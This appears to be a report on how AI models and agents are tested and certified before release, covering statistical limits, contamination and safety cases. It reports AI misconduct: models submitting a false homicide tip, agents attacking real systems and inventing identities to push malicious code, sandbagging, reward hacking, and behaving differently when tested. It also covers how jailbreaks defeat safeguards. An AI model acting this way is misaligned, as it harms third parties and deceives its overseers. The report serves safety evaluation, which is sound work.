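*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds these methods into a gate for updates to AI agents. The gate is meant to catch agents that have become worse after a change to their instructions, tools or underlying model. Cost is the main obstacle. Running 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents at $5 to $15 a run.

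Each scenario gets one of three verdicts. In the basic version, an agent passes if the lower end of its Wilson interval reaches the required pass rate, and fails if the upper end is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85%, 90 successes in 100 trials are inconclusive, but 180 in 200 are just enough to pass.

The gate deploys the update if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of what the agent can do, such as the tools it can use. It blocks the update if any scenario fails. If no scenario fails but some are inconclusive or coverage is too low, a person decides. The gate also corrects for the number of scenarios, since a large set will produce some failures by chance.

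In Bhardwaj's comparison, which used four language models and three kinds of task, Wald's test needed 22 trials on average instead of 100. The average cost of a check fell from 29 cents to 6 cents, a saving of about 78%. But the agents passed every trial, so the experiment measured the savings only for stable agents and didn't test how often the gate would stop a bad one.

Bhardwaj also compared records of how the agents worked, including their tool use and the length of their answers. This method detected changes in behaviour in 86% of comparisons, while pass rates showed no change. Such a change could be harmless, and the experiment included no deliberate faults. The paper's headline saving of 100% comes from reusing recorded runs, which don't yet exist for a new version of an agent.

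The published procedure also has a statistical weakness. It uses Wald's rule to decide when to stop testing, but then judges the results with a comparison designed for a fixed number of trials, so its stated error rates may not hold. Bhardwaj recommends fixed-size tests for release gates, even though they cost more, and the cheaper methods for routine updates.

### Failures too rare to test for

No stopping rule makes it practical to measure extremely rare failures in most safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, which means over a million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at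 once.

Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to see whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

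They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this exception than flight computers are, because testers can run many copies at once. At the prices in Bhardwaj's experiment, 3 million short trials would cost about $9,000. At $5 to $15 each, 3 million complex agent runs would cost $15 million to $45 million.

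Trials that are easy to run still need accurate grading. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. With this many trials, most of the graders would have to be AI models, which also make mistakes. If a grader catches only half of all failures, *n* trials with no detected failures support an upper limit of 6/*n* on the failure rate instead of 3/*n*. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, the test can't measure how common that kind is.

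Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. Suppose an observer with no useful prior knowledge sees a program run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *u* hours without failing is then *t*/(*t* + *u*), so it has an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, the program must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

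Fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair doesn't automatically apply afterward. Similarly, when a developer retrains a model after a failed test, the model's earlier passes may no longer hold.

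According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars, counting each mile as a trial. US road deaths ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

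It takes even more driving to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are more common, so demonstrating a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has now covered nearly the first of these distances. Its public crash record, *Safety Impact*, lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

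Waymo's record is strong evidence on injuries, because the difference is much larger than 20% and is based on hundreds of expected crashes. It doesn't show whether the cars meet RAND's benchmark for deaths, because Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reported that the cars drove only on city roads that Waymo had already mapped.

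Waymo also gathered these miles in service, so they could not have supported the initial decision to let the cars onto the road. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and judges readiness for release through a safety case, a structured argument backed by several kinds of evidence. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an email in which Strigini defended RAND's conclusion but noted that the calculation assumes no change in the system or its use. Miles driven by older software or in other cities therefore count fully only if those differences don't affect safety.

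### Where the formulas fail for AI

The formulas assume independent trials, but AI test questions are often variations of one another. Suppose a tester writes 30 requests and makes ten versions of each by changing a few words. If the model always treats the versions of a request alike, the 300 trials contain only 30 independent results, and a clean run supports a limit of 9.5%, not 1%. When the versions' results are only partly correlated, statisticians can estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *r* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones.

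Similarly, repeating one scenario many times can show how reliably an agent handles that scenario, but not how it will handle others. Bhardwaj also warns that a provider may return stored answers to repeated requests or update the model during a test. In either case, the runs would not be independent trials of one system.

Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their inputs. If a jailbreak appears in only one of every million randomly chosen requests, a random test of 3,000 requests has a 99.7% chance of missing it. But an attacker who knows the jailbreak can use it every time and share it with others. A random sample therefore estimates how often ordinary users will meet a failure, but not how hard someone has to work to cause one.

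Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the upper limit that 300 clean trials support, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A refusal rate such as Astra's 91.5% in cyber jailbreak tests therefore shows how the model responded to one set of attacks, not how likely it is to withstand a determined attacker. For misuse, a gate also needs evidence of how much time and skill a successful attack takes, and a limit on how many attempts a user can make before someone intervenes.

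Even without attackers, real use can differ from the test. Suppose that a model fails on 0.1% of common requests and 20% of an unusual kind. If the unusual kind makes up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.3%, and the model has about a 41% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the unusual kind makes up 10% of requests after release, the failure rate is 2.1%, more than twice the highest rate that a clean test seemed to allow. The calculation would also be unreliable if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

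Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. Knowing how a system is actually used can still improve a comparison. Waymo, for example, adjusts the human crash rates it uses as a benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An AI developer could weight test results to match the requests users send, but before release it has to predict those requests.

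### How other evidence reduces the testing

Testers usually know something about a system before they start, so requiring 3 million trials for every one-in-a-million claim would ignore useful evidence. A developer may know how similar systems performed, or may have a proof that part of the system cannot do something. Littlewood and Strigini's method can include this evidence. In a simple version, earlier evidence counts as *b* clean trials, and the limit after *n* new clean trials becomes 3/(*b* + *n*). If the earlier evidence counts as 2,000 trials, a tester needs only 1,000 new clean trials to support a limit of 0.1%.

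Justifying *b* is difficult. To support a one-in-a-million limit with 30,000 new trials, the earlier evidence must be equivalent to 2.97 million trials, or 99% of the total. The new test then adds very little, and the claim depends almost entirely on the prior belief.

Past success alone can't justify the belief that a system will almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has produced *n* successful products and no failures. For an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next product will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing, which is far too high when failures must be extremely rare.

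This calculation also assumes that the next product is like the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. The assumption is especially doubtful for frontier models, because developers build each one to do things its predecessors could not, and a predecessor's clean record is weak evidence about abilities it didn't have. A proof can be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may omit something that matters in use.

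Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain over testing alone. If a gate accepts less testing because of other evidence, it should require the developer to state how many trials that evidence replaces, and why. The developer should also show that the evidence concerns the same version of the system and similar uses, and that it doesn't miss the same problems as the tests.

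Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. A restricted release of an AI model can serve the same purpose if its early users resemble the later ones and the developer can detect failures and withdraw the model. This approach works for failures small enough to learn from. If one failure could kill thousands of people, the developer needs convincing evidence before the pilot begins.

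## Whether test results hold after release

Even a large test with no failures covers only the system testers ran, under the conditions they chose. The released system may have abilities the testers missed, behave differently with real users, or run with other tools and safeguards. Some of these differences make a system look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

### Weak elicitation

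Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities. A model that fails a hacking task after one plain request may succeed when testers let it run code, give it more time or train it on similar tasks. Attackers who work harder than the testers did can find abilities the test missed, so weak elicitation makes a gate more likely to pass a model that should fail.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites 2024 work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation (the methods used to draw out a model's abilities) made much more difference than changing the model version. A score reported without its elicitation method is therefore hard to interpret.

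Some developers promise to match the effort of likely attackers when testing their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to fine-tune its models (train them further on a narrow task), improve the prompts and connect whatever tools help most. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75%, partly because the company didn't say what resources it assumed attackers would have. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the testers did enough.

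### Test questions in the training data

A model's training data may have included a test's questions and answers, in which case its score partly measures recall. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this effect by training copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different data. A copy trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six tests. Another copy, trained on slightly fewer examples that included three repetitions of the tests, averaged 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, so the leaked questions produced more than half of that gain with far less training data.

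Leaks also occur in released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model was given a few examples from each of 20 tests and left to continue the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

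When test questions leak, the direction of the bias depends on what the test measures. A model that recalls answers to a test of dangerous ability looks more dangerous than it is, which can cause a false fail. This is why OpenAI discounted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. If the test measures accuracy or refusals, a model may handle the leaked questions well and new ones badly, which can cause a false pass.

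Testers keep questions private or write new ones so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked the second approach by having Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guess missing parts of test questions. All three guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing tests. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a private test set prevents only one cause of inflated scores, and an agent with web access may still come across the answers during the test.

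### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will understate how often it misbehaves after release, which makes a false pass more likely.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models for signs that they can tell tests from real use. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In every model, the best probe scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real-use prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All six models therefore contain information that helps distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't show that they act on it.

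Evidence is mixed on whether test results hold after release. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect on reasoning models' behaviour when the models said they were being tested.

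Experiments that alter a model's evaluation awareness internally are also hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found neurons involved in both evaluation awareness and refusal. If researchers suppress this awareness and the model refuses less, they may have weakened its refusals directly.

Even so, the problem has already made some test results unusable. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested. The tests put the model in extreme situations, such as having an opportunity to commit blackmail, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Whoever runs a gate should treat such a result as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

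Reading a model's activations may eventually help testers correct for its awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But they had planted the behaviour themselves, and the method works only for testers with access to the model's internals.

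### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also deliberately score low, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes a test for dangerous abilities more likely to pass a model that should fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models. Two had learned to hide an ability under certain conditions, and the other three hid nothing but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

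The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly suspecting all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. A gate that refused models on this kind of suspicion would therefore refuse many honest ones.

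Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. After training on a single correct example of the task, both sandbagging models performed at full ability. The same training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But certifiers can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

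The example has to come from the task being tested, because training on other tasks didn't work. Testers therefore need someone who can demonstrate the dangerous task correctly. The result may also overstate how well the method works, since Taylor and colleagues deliberately created the underperformance through training. Underperformance that arose without such training might be harder to correct.

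### Tests that do not resemble use

Many safety tests use invented scenarios or requests chosen because they caused trouble before. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it will be after release. A test full of difficult requests can exaggerate the overall failure rate, while a narrow one can miss a new kind of failure.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a more realistic method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an older model, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations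 from four releases.

Among types of prohibited content whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. In the simulation, the new model showed signs of believing it was being tested about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

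The method was less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It also samples ordinary use, so testers still need difficult prompts to study rare but severe failures. Outsiders can use a version based on public chat records, although Williams and colleagues found its predictions weaker.

For agents, which act over many steps, testers can measure realism directly. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) re-created 50 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a judge decide whether each copy or its original looked more realistic. Copies indistinguishable from the originals would win about half of the comparisons.

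### When a test causes harm

Realistic tests can be dangerous if they give an agent access to real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on outside systems during tests and internal work. The models submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

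In a July test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The instructions prohibited logins and purchases but not form submissions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic didn't discover the tip for more than two months. The company considered the real-world impact of the cases minimal.

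The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a more serious incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise involving seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

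AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. This made the test more informative about ability but less representative of the products on sale. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within its intended limits. The incident shows that the models could behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

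A model that believes a test is a simulation could also behave worse than it would in reality. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four earlier tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. When Anthropic edited one of the test records to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. In that case, at least, the mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

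By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It had also built a classifier to block attempts to break out of a test environment, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. AISI chose to control more finely which parts of the internet an agent can reach and to monitor each run. Complete disconnection is safer, but it can hide abilities that depend on online tools, so testers who disconnect a model need realistic copies of the websites and services it would use.

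### Differences between the tested and released systems

Even a realistic test can give the wrong result if the released system has different tools, safeguards or software from the one tested. If a developer tests a model without web access and then releases it with a browser, the test may miss dangerous abilities and wrongly pass the model. If testers remove filters that the product will have, they may overestimate the danger to the public.

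Williams and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by running GPT-5.4 in their test environment and comparing the results with the same model's behaviour in use. Mismatches between the two environments explained most of the largest errors in their predictions. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model misuses a tool to earn reward in training. They had predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. If the environments had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

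A system can also change after release even if nobody alters the model. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a bug that affected the quality of some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September 2025. A bug in a safety filter could likewise make earlier test results out of date.

### Missing abilities and working safeguards

A developer can justify a release by showing either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards prevent misuse of that ability. These two kinds of evidence hold up differently over time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) separately estimates a model's dangerous ability and how often it answers dangerous questions, then multiplies the two.

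Suppose model A can complete 80% of a set of dangerous tasks and model B can complete only 5%, but each answers only 2% of requests for them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks it can complete | 80% | 5% |
| Requests that get useful help, with safeguards working | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Requests that get useful help after a jailbreak raises the answer rate to 90% | 72% | 4.5% |

Both models look safe before the jailbreak, but model A's safety depends almost entirely on its safeguards. Once someone posts a new jailbreak online, other users can copy it the same day. The developer's test report is still accurate about the attacks that testers tried, but it no longer supports releasing model A.

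Evidence about ability usually stays valid longer, but it is hard to obtain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful ability. As models become more capable, developers will also have fewer chances to argue that a model lacks such an ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* studied two model families, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, and found that the difference in dangerous ability with and without safeguards grew with model size.

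If a system passes because of its safeguards, the developer should be required to watch for new jailbreaks and to restrict the system quickly if it can't fix one. A developer can't restrict a model whose weights are public, since users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall every copy. For such a model, a gate should rely mainly on tests with the safeguards removed.

### Tying a certificate to a configuration

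A certificate can identify a model's weights by a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does. It should also list the other parts of the system that affect test results: the developer's standing instructions, the tools, the filters, the limits on running time and the rules about who has access. Tuan and Sanyal's rule that any change to an agent's code or model cancels its certificate is simple, but repeating every test after every small update would be expensive. A gate could instead require repeating only the tests that a change affects.

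| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Abilities and safeguards |
| New tools or a longer running time | Abilities, and safeguards for the new uses |
| Different filters or standing instructions | Safeguards |
| Access for a wider group of users | Safeguards and monitoring |
| Publication of the weights | Abilities with safeguards removed |
| Discovery of a better elicitation method | Abilities |
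| Discovery of a new jailbreak | Safeguards |

The last two changes can happen without any action by the developer, so a rule that covers only product updates would miss them. Certifiers could also approve some routine changes in advance, as regulators do for certain medical devices, if the developer specifies the limits of each change and the tests it will run.

A certificate should have an expiry date even if the configuration stays the same, because people may start to use the system differently. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than when a new model replaced it. OpenAI also updated its standing instructions during these periods, so changes in use may explain only part of the variation.

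### What staged release adds

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group first and widens access if the results are good. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models first to selected partners. A staged release lets a developer observe things that a laboratory can only imitate, such as how users adapt over weeks and how an agent behaves with a company's real files and software.

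The evidence is stronger if the developer records its predictions before the release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before they looked at the measurements from real use, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit. A gate could require recorded predictions at each stage, and allow wider access only if the observed rates are below a stated limit and close to the predictions. A large prediction error would be a reason to pause even if the observed rate were acceptable, because it would show that the developer's tests were a poor guide to the next stage.

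The first group of users has to be large enough to reveal the failures that matter. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 conversations. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out a rate that high takes about 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour. A thousand users could produce that many in a few weeks, although their conversations would not be fully independent.

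Selected partners also differ from the public. A security company that wants to keep its access has little reason to attack the model's safeguards, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards will withstand attacks by criminals. The developer can get stronger evidence by paying outside experts to attack the same version while the first group uses it.

All of this depends on noticing failures when they happen. Anthropic took more than two months to find one false police tip in the records of its own test. If a developer needs that long to find a failure, a four-week stage could end with no recorded failures only because nobody has found them yet.

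## How evidence becomes a case for release

Even after thorough testing, a developer still has to work out whether the results justify release. The same refusal rate might be reassuring if each failure gives an attacker only a small hint, but alarming if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster. Connecting the rate to the harm requires further claims about who will use the model, what those people could do without it, and how closely the test resembled real use, and these claims can be checked only if someone writes them down.

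A safety case sets out in writing the argument that a system is safe to release. It starts with a top claim, such as that a model will not help anyone build a weapon, and specifies the version, users and conditions the claim covers. It then breaks the top claim into supporting claims that would together make it true, gives the evidence for each, and records the remaining doubts. Choosing the supporting claims is the hardest step, because if one is missing, evidence for the others cannot make up for it.

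### A short safety case

In an invented example, a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. To make "help" measurable, the developer defines it before testing as an increase of at least 20 percentage points in the share of novices who succeed at the laboratory work. The case covers public use of one version of the model for 12 months. It doesn't cover trained biologists or a copy of the model with published weights.

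| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every known route to the weapon requires laboratory work that novices can rarely do | Interviews with weapons experts | There may be a route that nobody has considered |
| 2. The model gives novices little help with this work | In a trial using a harmless task, 3 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 2 of 40 with web search alone | The trial is small |
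| 3. The trial brought out the model's full ability | Testers removed the safeguards and fine-tuned the model on biology | Someone may find a better method |
| 4. The harmless task is no harder than the real work | Experts compared the two | Nobody can test this directly |
| 5. The trial covered every feature that the public will get | A list of the product's features | The developer may add more |

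A 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 10 points lower with the model to about 15 points higher. A 20-point increase would therefore be hard to reconcile with the trial, and the case looks sound.

Suppose a reviewer notices that the product accepts photographs, while the version in the trial accepted only text. A novice could photograph a failed step and ask what went wrong. The developer repeats the trial with photographs, and 14 of 40 novices succeed with the model, 30 percentage points more than with web search alone. The fifth claim was false, so the evidence for the second did not apply to the product. The top claim therefore fails, even though the other three claims are sound.

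Some faults do much less damage. If the developer had also cited the model's low score on a written biology exam, and the exam turned out to be badly marked, the case would still hold because none of the five claims depends on that score.

The case for release depends on all five claims being true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If a reviewer gives each claim a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 23% if the claims are independent, and could be as high as 25% if they aren't.

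### Four lines of argument

The argument in the example is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can also argue that safeguards prevent the harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that the benefits of release outweigh the remaining risk. Real cases usually combine these arguments.

An inability argument requires tasks about as hard as the dangerous one, strong elicitation and clear failures. Evaluators are running short of tasks that the best models fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly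 on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

When tests become too easy to show a model's limits, developers rely on more subjective evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Most of its autonomy tests were already too easy for the models, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Staff who use a model every day know a lot about its limits, but 16 of them can't say much about what a determined outsider could get it to do, and they work for the company that wants to release it.

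A safeguards argument can succeed even if the model is very capable. The developer has to show how much effort an attack takes, how quickly someone would notice it, and that the safeguards are running for everyone they are supposed to cover. A blog analysis titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a failure on the last point, an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. As a result, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak test on a working classifier would not have revealed the gap, so the case also needs operating records.

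A trust argument claims that the model would not cause serious harm even if it could. The evidence comes from the model's training, its behaviour in tests and its internal workings. For current models, some of this evidence counts against the argument. In AISI's hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The exercise was a fair test because the safeguards were off, and a trust argument is about what the model does when nothing stops it. Anthropic blamed its recent incidents partly on poor operational security, but also on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

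Good behaviour in tests is useful evidence only if the tests would catch a badly behaved model. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on this point, questioning how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognise a test. An untrustworthy model could also do damage inside the company before anyone considers releasing it. For risks from misalignment, METR therefore sees more promise in periodically assessing a whole company than in assessing one model at its public release.

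An argument from benefits needs estimates of the good and harm of a release, compared with both delay and refusal. Otherwise, a developer can claim the whole value of a model when the real choice is whether to release it now or in two months. The benefits also have to come from the model in question. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report has a section on the benefits of the company operating as a frontier developer. Even if that argument is sound, the company could reuse it for almost any release, so it can't help in deciding which models should pass a gate.

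### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the closest things to a public safety case for a frontier model. Its section on misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, up from very low in the previous report.

Anthropic supports this conclusion with eight claims. It considers the models unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and it considers severe misalignment that affects everything a model does very unlikely. Anthropic thinks its monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe if one of these problems did occur, though it is less confident that they would work against this kind of severe misalignment.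 It also claims that it has considered enough threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

Anthropic has four lines of evidence that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. Each line on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. At least two of them might, because experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend heavily on behaviour that a model could change if it recognised a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

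METR based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR did not change any of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

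The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

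METR accepted the inability argument and gave much less weight to safeguards and trust. A more capable successor could invalidate the inability argument entirely, and METR's tests had already failed to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. The developer should therefore have to make a new case for the next model.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It also drew on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field, among other evidence. So a reviewer can believe a conclusion and still find that the developer has not established it. Reviewers at a gate should assess both the conclusion and the developer's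 case for it. If they assess only the conclusion, a developer can pass with a poor case because the reviewers happen to have other evidence.

### Criteria that a system can fail

A system can fail a criterion only if someone has defined what counts as failure, and it is hard to see what observation would contradict a claim that risk is "low". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove.

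Deciding this beforehand makes it harder to fit the criterion to the result, but the threshold also has to be clear. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR had access to extensive non-public data, so limited access alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Outsiders have little chance of resolving it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

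Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. Revisions can improve a threshold. To guard against revisions made to help a model pass, whoever runs the gate could apply the old version to any model already under assessment and publish the results under both versions.

Publishing negative results is another sign that a criterion has some force, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. Its August report disclosed the classifier gap and an instance in which agents had unmonitored, unrestricted access to sensitive resources. These disclosures give readers reason to be less confident in the company's monitoring.

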